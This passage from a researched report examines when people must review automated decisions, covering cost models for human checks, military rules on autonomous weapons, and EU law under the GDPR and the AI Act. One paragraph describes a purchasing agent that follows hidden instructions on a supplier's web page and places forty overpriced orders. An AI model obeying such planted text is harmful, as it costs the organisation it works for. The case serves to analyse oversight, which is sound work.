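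That result depends on both kinds of mistake costing the same, and often they don't. If wrongly holding back a good invoice costs only 200 euros, the hurried reviewer's mistakes of this kind cost about 2 euros per invoice instead of 49, and the review easily pays for itself. An organisation should therefore estimate the cost of each kind of mistake separately. It also has to measure *d* and *f*, for instance by slipping known errors into the reviewer's queue, because real catch rates vary widely.

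### Sending only doubtful cases to people

The test above treats every case alike, but many systems give a confidence score for each output. An organisation can use this score to send a case to a person whenever the estimated chance of error is above the threshold.

Suppose 1,000 invoices contain 20 errors, and the system marks 100 invoices as uncertain, which contain 15 of those errors. If the hurried reviewer checked all 1,000, the organisation would lose about 4 euros per invoice. If the same reviewer checked only the uncertain 100, it would gain about 390 euros per invoice checked, after paying for the review. A reviewer who isn't worth paying to check everything can be very valuable when checking only the uncertain cases, provided those cases aren't just as hard for the reviewer as for the system.

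The threshold for acting alone should also depend on the stakes. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) defines a "delegation envelope" within which an AI agent may act. At the boundary, the agent must ask. Outside the envelope, it must refer the matter to a person or do nothing. The more severe the action, the more confident the agent must be that it satisfies every condition for acting alone, including those on evidence, procedure and institutional authority.

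Utah's system refers uncertain prescription renewals to clinicians. Zach Boyd, who heads the state's AI office, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the system had been too cautious and often sent doctors uncontroversial cases. Unnecessary referrals waste some of the doctors' time, but they are safer than renewing a prescription that a doctor should have reviewed.

The dangerous failure is a mistake made with high confidence. If the invoice system's confidence scores were unrelated to its errors, the 100 "uncertain" invoices would contain about 2 of the 20 errors, and the other 18 would pass unseen. The image classifier that relied on snow to recognise wolves could have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf with complete confidence.

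A score that was once reliable can also go out of date. It reflects the cases used to develop and test the system, so it may stay high when fraudsters change their methods or a hospital starts to treat different patients. One critic of the Utah pilot told The Philadelphia Inquirer that patients' medical history or situation has often changed after six months, so a drug that was right before may not be right now. If the software's data doesn't include the change, the change won't lower the score.

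Confidence-based routing therefore needs a random check of the confident cases. HLTH (2026), a health-industry outlet, describes Utah's plan as human review of the first 250 refills, then of a 10% sample, and eventually random audits. Such evidence accumulates slowly. Even if doctors found no errors in 250 refills and missed none, they could rule out only an error rate above about 1.2%, with 95% confidence. That may be enough if the mistakes are harmless, but it is far from enough if they could be fatal.

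### What the cost test leaves out

Some laws require a person to take part in certain decisions, so an organisation has to set those decisions aside before it calculates the costs and savings of human review. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, treat these legal requirements as a limit outside that calculation. The system may take none of these decisions alone, even if human review costs more than it saves.

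The test also works poorly for irreversible harm. An average loss of 5,000 euros may come from many losses of about that size, or from thousands of trivial ones and a single catastrophe. *L* also has to include harm to everyone affected, not just to the organisation doing the calculation. An insurer that wrongly refuses a treatment saves money at first, while the patient bears the illness. Where no payment could make up for the harm, it makes more sense to keep the system from making the decision than to put a price on the harm. Utah removed several drugs, including one for irregular heartbeats, from its list after safety concerns.

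Another assumption is that each case stands alone, and it fails when many cases share the same error. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a purchasing agent that may place orders of up to 50,000 rupees. A supplier's web page contains hidden instructions to treat a rival as unavailable, and the agent follows them. It places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread the page might have made one bad order.

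They add this effect to a formula for the average cost per action:

T(a) = c·(1 − a) + h·a·(1 + βa)

Here *a* is the share of actions that nobody reviews, *c* the cost of a review, *h* the expected harm from an unreviewed action and *β* how strongly errors spread. If errors don't spread (β = 0), the agent should do everything alone whenever the expected harm is less than the cost of a review. With β = 1.5, it should act alone in about 78% of cases if the expected harm is 30% of the cost of a review, and in about 8% of cases if the expected harm is 80% of that cost. The direction of this effect is more trustworthy than the figures. Darapaneni and colleagues say that nobody has estimated these quantities for real agents, and the formula assumes that a review removes all the harm, which is optimistic, as the case of the hurried reviewer shows.

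Someone who approves the forty orders one by one may still miss an error common to all of them, since each order could look reasonable alone. A cap on the day's total spending, or an alert when one supplier suddenly gets all the orders, would catch the error sooner.

Finally, some decisions may belong to people however accurate the system is. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* reserves four decisions for people: changing what a system is supposed to do, widening its operating limits, accepting the remaining risk and replacing a model. It argues that every automatic check compares the output with a stated requirement, and that only the people the system is for are entitled to say the requirement is wrong. This is a claim about authority, so better test scores do not weaken it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) makes a related distinction between tasks whose success is a matter of fact and those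 whose success is a matter of preference.

A critic could object that anyone can say "only people may decide this" about any decision. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* partly allows for this objection because it bases human accountability on current law, which a country could change. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), it also remains unclear which important decisions frontier AI companies will keep for people as their systems improve. Anthropic, for example, is considering human approval for "certain decisions" in AI research but has not said which.

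### Writing the rule down

In *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025), Mao, Keung and colleagues argue that developers should specify human oversight as precisely as they specify security or privacy, including where human judgment applies and how people review or override a decision. In their user study, experts rated requirements written with their method higher on six of seven quality measures than those written with a standard method. Most participants were students, and nobody has yet tested the method on a real industrial project.

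A delegation rule for the invoice system might contain the following:

- **Decision.** The system may approve an invoice and schedule its payment.
- **Operational design domain.** The supplier is an existing one, its bank details have not changed, and the invoice matches a purchase order and is for no more than 10,000 euros. Outside these conditions the system must not act alone.
- **Total limit.** The system may approve no more than 100,000 euros a day.
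- **Doubtful cases.** They go to the accounts team. If nobody is available, the invoice waits.
- **Owner.** The finance director approved the rule and answers for its results.
- **Expiry.** The permission ends after six months unless the owner renews it.
- **Withdrawal.** The permission stops if an audit of 200 invoices finds more than three errors, if the supplier of the software changes the model, or if the accounts team can no longer keep up with its queue.

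If an AI system's permission to act alone has an expiry date, someone has to make a case for renewing it, rather than the usual case for withdrawing it. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, applies this to the AI agent that runs its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues an authorisation for that run alone. It states which employee records the agent may use, what expenses it may accept and the most it may transfer, and secure hardware blocks anything else.

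The triggers for withdrawing a system's permission to act alone should include changes to the system as well as bad results. Canadian departments must update their assessment of a system when its function or scope changes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* calls for new measurements whenever an organisation changes a model or its supplier, because a check that worked well on the old model may miss the new one's mistakes.

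Before an organisation lets an AI system do more alone, it needs evidence specific to that change. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) distinguish three kinds of improvement that people often confuse: the system chooses better actions, it gains access to more tools, or its operators get better at authorising, checking and undoing what it does. They find the third much less well documented than the others. They recommend giving AI more scope only where there is evidence that people can detect its failures and recover from them, which a more capable model does not provide by itself.

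An organisation should also decide who can suspend a rule. Utah's AI office approved the Doctronic pilot, but the state's medical board worried about the lack of clinical oversight. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by July the board wanted the pilot halted. In October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) listed the pilot as one of four in the state.

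## How do militaries set limits on what weapons may do without a human?

Militaries set rules at two levels for what a weapon may do without a human. A commander who is about to use a weapon limits what it may attack, where and for how long. Long before that, a defence ministry decides which kinds of weapon its forces may develop and who has to approve them. Governments have also spent more than a decade discussing whether to add international rules. In 2026, an American AI company clashed with the Pentagon because it insisted on its own limits.

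### What a commander sets before activation

Nobody may be able to correct an autonomous weapon system once it is running, so militaries exercise much of their control through its settings. The first setting is the type of target it may attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, a drone that has been able to find and destroy enemy radar transmitters since the early 1990s. A weapon that reacts only to military radar signals is much less likely to hit a school bus than one that homes in on hot engines, though it could still strike a radar next to a school.

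The number of vehicles a weapon is likely to meet that it could mistake for its target depends on the area it searches multiplied by the time it spends searching. Suppose a tractor or other such vehicle enters each square kilometre about once every ten hours. A weapon that searches one square kilometre for half an hour will meet one on about one mission in 20. A weapon with the same sensor that searches 20 square kilometres for four hours will meet an average of eight per mission.

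A cap on the number of attacks limits the damage when the other settings fail. A drone that destroys itself on impact can attack only once, but a swarm or a gun with thousands of rounds needs a limit in its software.

Commanders also want to be able to call off an attack, which usually requires a radio link that an enemy can jam. Ukrainian intelligence reported that in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that keeps working without a link and can reportedly choose its own targets. If nobody can recall a weapon, its other limits have to be tighter, and it needs a timer or boundary that ends the attack automatically.

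### A ship that defends itself

Naval guns such as the American Phalanx can detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles without anyone approving the shot, because there may be no time for approval. A missile flying at 300 metres a second hits the ship 80 seconds after it comes into view 24 kilometres away. If eight arrived together, an officer approving each shot would have ten seconds per missile, including the time the gun needs to fire. If the missiles flew three times as fast, the officer would have about three seconds for each.

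The crew can let the gun fire without their approval because every other limit is tight. They turn on the automatic mode when they expect an attack and turn it off afterwards. The gun fires only at close range, at objects whose speed and course resemble a missile's. At sea, often little else nearby fits that description, and the crew can usually see what is there. They are "on the loop", meaning they can stop the gun, but they have so little time that they are more likely to stop the second burst than the first.

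The same settings can be dangerous elsewhere. An aircraft flying fast towards the ship may look like a missile, and American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq in 2003. The crew therefore have to judge the surroundings as much as the gun when they decide whether to turn on the automatic mode.

### Five levels of control

The lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini argue that no single level of control suits every weapon. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control* (2020), they start from three roles that the human should play. As a fail-safe, the person stops a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians. The person also makes it possible to hold someone legally accountable. As a moral agent, the person ensures that a human makes the decisions that affect other people's lives and dignity.

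They then use five levels, adapted from work by the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

| Level | What the software does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supports the operator at most | Selects the target and starts the attack |
| 2 | Suggests several targets | Chooses which to attack |
| 3 | Selects a target | Must approve before the attack |
| 4 | Selects and attacks targets | Supervises and can abort |
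| 5 | Selects and attacks targets | Sets the mission's goals beforehand and then plays no part |

Amoroso and Tamburrini want the strictest levels to apply by default, with states agreeing on exceptions for particular weapons and uses. Level 4 could be acceptable for systems that only defend against objects such as missiles, a category that includes the ship. They reject level 5 unless the limits on where and when the weapon can operate are so tight that people still effectively determine what it attacks.

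The default requires anyone who wants less human control to justify it, which is easier to enforce than a general demand for "meaningful" control. But the levels describe only who acts, and a level 3 operator who approves everything on the screen fills none of the three roles. The commander's settings also matter, because two level 5 weapons can search areas of very different sizes.

### What American policy requires

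The U.S. Department of Defense's rules are in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The directive classifies weapons mainly by what the operator does. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can attack without that selection. An "operator-supervised" weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operators can step in and stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage.

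The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) equates semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop and operator-supervised ones with a human on the loop. These terms match only loosely. A missile that locks on to its target after launch counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that its sensor will detect only the targets they chose, even though the crew do not approve the target it locks on to.

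The limits of a "specific target group" are also unclear. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a whole class of target, such as one model of tank, does not. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive does not settle whether the drones may hunt them one by one. If the drones then attack unlawfully, it is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible.

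A weapon's classification depends on its intended use as well as its technology. The American company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can carry out an entire mission by itself, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each strike. Used that way, it is semi-autonomous. American commanders must obtain senior approval before switching such a weapon to a use that requires it. But outsiders find it hard to check how an army uses a weapon. Analysts still disagree about whether the Turkish Kargu-2 drone chose its own targets in Libya's civil war, and its manufacturer disputes that it did.

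All these weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The government has deliberately kept "appropriate" flexible. In a 2018 paper that the Congressional Research Service quotes, it explained that the right level can vary with the weapon, the kind of warfare and even the function within one weapon. Judgment here means involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, so a commander who sets the area and time but lets the software choose the targets may have exercised enough judgment.

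The United States therefore has no general rule that a human must be in the loop, and no ban on autonomous weapons. A defence official told the news outlet NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the directive's text does not require this.

The directive requires two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. The vice chairman and two under secretaries, one of them different from the first review, must approve it again before forces use it. At the first review, they check, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgment, takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets, and keeps each attack within the time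 and area that the commander intended. A weapon that cannot stay within those limits must stop or request further input. At the second review, they check that the weapon has been tested under realistic conditions, including an enemy's attempts to interfere, and look for evidence that trained operators can understand the controls.

An approval covers only what the officials reviewed. If the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially, the weapon needs a new review. This requirement matters more as software updates become more frequent. Organisations can write similar triggers into civilian delegation rules.

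Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles, against sudden or mass attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as electronic interference, against equipment.

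The two defensive exemptions apply only to weapons that select objects rather than people as targets. The ship's gun fits the second exemption, much as it fits the exception Amoroso and Tamburrini would make. Exempt weapons must still go through testing and the ordinary legal review.

In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review. The Pentagon must still test the weapon, review its legality and ensure that it allows appropriate human judgment. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify it of any waiver and to report every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

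The directive sets strict procedures but leaves the substance of the decisions to a few senior people. It sets no maximum area or duration and, outside the exemptions, does not rule out any type of target. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. Its value depends heavily on who conducts the reviews and how willing they are to refuse approval.

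### The update ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year afterwards. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), does not specify what should change. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for systems that people can control. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when needed, which would be difficult with a weapon cut off from its operator.

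No update had become public by early December, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon missed the deadline or finished a revision without publicising it. By law it must tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days. Meanwhile, its plans for using such weapons are moving ahead. A Pentagon memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the initial operation of a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which will bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. The milestones listed in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) do not include a revised directive.

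The deadline worried some in Congress. Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons and software that recommends targets from leading to strikes on American troops. He also warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause such strikes. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was less concerned. He told NOTUS he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons, but wanted Congress to write the central role of human decisions into law.

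The directive may no longer cover the right things. It applies to weapon systems, but the military now uses much of its AI before anyone fires a weapon. Software can combine sensor data, identify a possible target, rank it and propose which unit should attack. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, proposes treating this software "kill chain" as a weapon system in its own right, and its *Defining Autonomy* calls for redefining lethal autonomous weapons accordingly.

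The proposal would close a gap. A program could pick a building, and an officer who knows only what the program shows them could send a piloted aircraft to bomb it. The aircraft is not an autonomous weapon, but the software would have largely made the choice. During the war in Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. A broad definition would cause problems, because maps, translation tools and intelligence databases all contribute to targeting. Reviewers would need to focus on software that nominates or ranks targets, or that changes what an officer would otherwise have chosen.

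The Pentagon may already be relying more on such software. *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), Life.ru's Russian summary of a Bloomberg report, describes an update to American targeting doctrine that gives AI a larger future role in choosing targets. This evidence is second-hand, and the larger role could be anything from sorting images to proposing strikes.

Senators have drafted rules that would cover some of this planning software. NOTUS reports that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would forbid the military from letting AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon and from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Pentagon would also have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep human authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly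 amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). Putting these duties into law would make them harder for a defence secretary to withdraw. But the bill uses the directive's key phrase without defining it, so the requirement would be just as vague.

### British and Australian wording

Britain's main military rules on AI, from November 2024, require "appropriate human oversight". In its wider policy, it promises "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". "Context-appropriate" leaves about as much discretion as the American "appropriate", even though "meaningful human control" sounds stricter. NATO speaks of appropriate judgment and care, and adds that human responsibility must be clear.

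Australia has been more reluctant to adopt the campaigners' phrase. In September 2025, 42 states called for meaningful human control in a joint statement at the UN talks without Australia, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website. Australia told the talks in 2019 that it relies on a "system of control" that runs from design and legal review through training to the orders for a particular operation.

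That approach fits the idea that control before, during and after use should work together. It also makes it harder to assign responsibility for a failure, because the people responsible for each stage can blame those at another. None of these formulas specifies how large an area a commander should allow or when to insist on approval, so the practical differences between countries probably lie in their orders and training, much of which is secret.

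### The talks at the United Nations

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. A formal group of government experts took over in 2017. The forum works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. The UN's *New Agenda for Peace* set 2026 as the target for a binding treaty.

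The experts' draft text calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines "judgement", the word the United States prefers, with "control", the word campaigners prefer, and requires more or less of each depending on the context. A government that wants new limits can read it as requiring real control over each attack, while one that doesn't can read it as describing what its commanders already do. The phrase could still be useful if the rules listed what context includes, such as the presence of civilians or the length of the search.

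The experts' mandate runs to the end of 2026, and governments still disagree about whether any rules should be binding. The group has considered proposals for both political declarations and regulation, according to the Congressional Research Service. Just Security attributes the slow progress partly to disagreement over how to define the weapons.

### Is a treaty needed?

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, recommended a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The treaty would ban those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as the use of autonomous weapons against people. It would limit the targets, duration, area and scale of use of all others. These weapons could operate only in certain situations, such as where no civilians are present, and people would have to be able to supervise them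 and turn them off in time.

These are almost exactly the settings a careful commander would choose for the ship's gun. The Red Cross would make them a legal duty for every commander, including those who are careless or under pressure to win quickly. It would also go further by banning the targeting of people, partly because it is difficult to recognise from sensor data that someone is a civilian, is wounded or is trying to surrender, and partly because it believes a machine should not decide to kill.

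About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. They worry about malfunctions, accountability and whether the weapons can obey the laws of war. Those laws require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. The second requirement is especially hard to program because the value of a target can change within minutes for reasons that no sensor detects. Campaigners also want rules in place before many armies depend on the weapons.

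Opponents of a treaty reply that existing law already forbids indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks, whatever the weapon, and that commanders are responsible for obeying it. The American government adds that automated targeting can make strikes on military objectives more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. A person under fire may be tired, frightened or angry, and may fire too soon. Requiring human approval would also make weapons useless where the enemy jams communications, and on the ship it could lead to the crew's deaths.

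The ship is a weak argument against the Red Cross proposal, which would allow the ship's gun, but a much better one against requiring a person to approve every attack. The claim about accuracy also depends on the setting. A sensor may be better than a person at recognising a tank in the open but worse in a town full of damaged vehicles and civilians. Only tests in similar conditions can show whether the sensor or the person is more accurate.

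Existing law binds commanders but doesn't specify how long a weapon may search for targets or how well they must understand it. A treaty could supply some of that detail, but compliance would be hard to verify. An inspector who examines a drone may not be able to tell whether its users normally approve each strike, and a government could change the software after the inspector leaves. The case for a treaty is therefore stronger for rules that leave visible evidence, such as which targets a weapon is built to attack, than for rules about the quality of an operator's judgment.

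### When a supplier sets the limits

In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy that companies selling it AI models must allow "any lawful use" of them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop contract restrictions against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of people in the United States. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Pentagon's response in February and March as unprecedented coercion of a leading American technology firm. It included designating Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, and the two sides went to court.

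Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove essential to national defence, but that current frontier models were not reliable enough to power them. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving them. The company did not object to weapons in which a person still chose the targets.

"Any lawful use" also permits more than it sounds, because no American law prohibits autonomous weapons in general. The main protection is a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite or waive. A supplier that accepted the clause would rely on rules that might change during the contract, as the president's order in June confirmed.

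The Pentagon argued that authority over how the country fights should rest with elected leaders and the officers under them, because they answer for it and a company does not. An official told NOTUS that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for using AI lawfully. If every supplier could add its own conditions, commanders might discover mid-operation that a tool would not do what they needed. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has said the military is developing procedures that allow different levels of autonomy depending on the risk, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*.

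Each side met part of the tracing condition. Anthropic's engineers were well placed to know where Claude fails, but the commanders, who could not know the model as well, would order an attack and answer for it. A contract limit draws on the engineers' knowledge, but only to permit or forbid a use. The Pentagon could get more from that knowledge by including the supplier's test results in the senior review, so that officials with the authority to refuse a weapon also know what its software gets wrong.

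Trump sided with the Pentagon in June. Under the White House memorandum, no company may be able to disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This rule covers technical control over a deployed model rather than contract clauses about permitted uses, but the memorandum also discourages those clauses. It tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, interprets this as including companies that keep limiting government use. An agency that still needs such a supplier can grant a waiver for up to a year.

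## When does civil law require a human to take part in a decision?

Suppose a woman applies online for a personal loan. A credit agency sends the bank a score, the bank's software recommends refusal, and a clerk clicks "confirm" after four seconds without opening her file. Whether the law treats this as a human decision depends mostly on where she lives. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will separately require people to oversee the bank's software. Britain and California have newer tests of whether the clerk's part counts as human involvement.

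### The rule against purely automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats the right as a ban, so a company can break the rule even if nobody complains.

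A company may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must include its own safeguards. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.

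The bank therefore has two ways to comply. It can have a person make the decision, in which case Article 22 and its safeguards don't apply, or it can automate the decision under an exception and have a person intervene if an applicant asks. Wilson and colleagues think the vast majority of AI systems probably fall outside the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions, and warn that the public may learn very little about the systems that fall outside them.

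Article 22 doesn't define "solely", but in guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that a company cannot avoid the rule by fabricating human involvement. Under the guidelines, a decision is still solely automated if staff routinely apply a computer's result without any real influence on it. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines do not bind judges, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reasoned similarly in 2023. Uber said its staff had reviewed the decisions to shut several drivers out of its app, but the court found that the staff's involvement was little more than symbolic.

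By this standard, the loan clerk's involvement doesn't count. The legal test is stricter than the causal test that Baum and Laux propose. The clerk is in the loop because no refusal goes out without her click, but the refusal is probably still an automated decision in law.

### When a score is already a decision

The clerk is the last person in a process that began at the credit agency. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after Germany's main credit agency, the CJEU had to decide whether the agency's score could itself be the decision. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) pointed out that this was the court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

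A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase entries she said were wrong. The agency told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose which factors it had used and how much each counted, calling these trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act, so she took the case to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

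The CJEU applied three conditions, all of which must be met: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must significantly affect the person. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. The second condition caused little argument, because software had produced the score. For the third, the court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' finding that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when a consumer's score was too low. Since the score played a "determining role" in whether a person got credit, producing it was an automated decision in its own right.

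The court was also worried about a loophole. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the agency would not have to explain its scoring because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain it because it generally did not know how the agency had calculated the score. OQ would have had a right to the information but no way to get it from either company. The privacy lawyer Ruth Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, concludes that Article 22 now binds the credit agency as well as the lender.

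### What this means for systems that only recommend

After SCHUFA, whether a human must take part in a decision depends very little on the supplier describing its software as advisory, as suppliers often do, because the court looked at what usually happens to people after a low score. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that on the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner compared credit agencies to the many AI systems that prepare decisions for someone else to make.

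The override rate can therefore be legal evidence. If a hospital, employer or benefits office follows a system's recommendation in 99 of 100 cases, a claimant can argue that the recommendation was the decision. Polish job-centre clerks' handling of profiles would have looked much like the German banks' treatment of low scores. To answer this argument, an organisation would have to show that its staff weigh other information and that this information sometimes changes the result. Telling staff to reject a few more recommendations would not be enough.

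The court did not say how heavily a lender must rely on a score, and the phrase "almost all cases" leaves it unclear whether a lower share, such as 70%, would be enough.

The other difficulty is that the case involved three parties, and the court tied its concern about the loophole to that arrangement. A bank that calculates its own scores can't shift responsibility to an outside agency, and it can explain its own method. The broad reading of "decision" could still cover its scores, but a lawyer for the bank would argue that the court's reasoning doesn't apply and that the only issue is whether the clerk's review was genuine. The court didn't set a test for that because the case didn't require one.

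### What the AI Act requires of the provider

Under the GDPR, a genuine human decision takes a case out of Article 22. The AI Act instead classifies a system by its purpose, and it lists assessing a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement doesn't change that purpose, so a provider can't avoid the high-risk rules by requiring a person to approve the output. A system is exempt if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, for example, but never if it profiles people, as a credit score does. The draft also treats several linked components as one system if their combined output materially influences a decision about someone, which would stop a supplier from splitting a scoring system into parts that look harmless.

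The Act puts separate duties on the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* page covers the provider's duties in five paragraphs.

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design a high-risk system, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Oversight matters particularly where risks remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements.

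Under paragraph 3, the measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider may build them into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a provider of credit software might build a screen that hides the recommendation until the clerk has looked at the application. It might instead write in the manual that clerks should look at the application first. This is cheaper, but clerks can ignore it much more easily.

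Paragraph 4 lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

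The explicit mention of automation bias is unusual in legislation, but the duty is modest. The provider must enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, and a warning in a training course might be enough. Overseers who know about the bias may still not resist it. The duty also falls on the company that sells the software, although the bank sets the clerk's daily quota.

These four paragraphs don't require a person to look at each decision. Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 requires a different kind of human involvement from the one lawyers widely read into Article 22 of the GDPR. A bank may satisfy the AI Act by having an overseer who watches the scoring system and can intervene, even if most refusals go out without a person seeing them. The bank would then have to justify those refusals under one of the GDPR's exceptions.

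Paragraph 5 is the exception, and it applies to remote biometric identification, such as software that picks faces out of a crowd and matches them to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Suppose each checker would accept 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only 4%. If the second checker simply follows the first one's approval, both will accept 20%, so separate verification matters as much as having two people. Even two independent checkers may make the same mistake about a man who closely resembles a suspect.

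The Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both checkers to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the person who operates the system. EU or national law may also waive the two-person check on the grounds that it is disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the settings where a false match can do most harm.

### What the bank has to do

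People who oversee a system need the authority to override it as well as a well-designed way to do so. The deployer's central duty, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, is to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk of the kind the Act defines, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. It must also tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, a decision about them.

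Competence and authority correspond fairly closely to the knowledge and causal power that Sterz and colleagues require of an effective overseer. "Support" could also include enough time, which Cigna's doctors lacked even though they had the qualifications and the authority to approve a claim. A regulator could reasonably say that an employer which allows four seconds per loan is not supporting its clerks. But the Act sets no minimum time or maximum caseload, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. A bank that follows the internal governance rules in financial services law also counts as meeting the duty to monitor the system.

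### When the duties start

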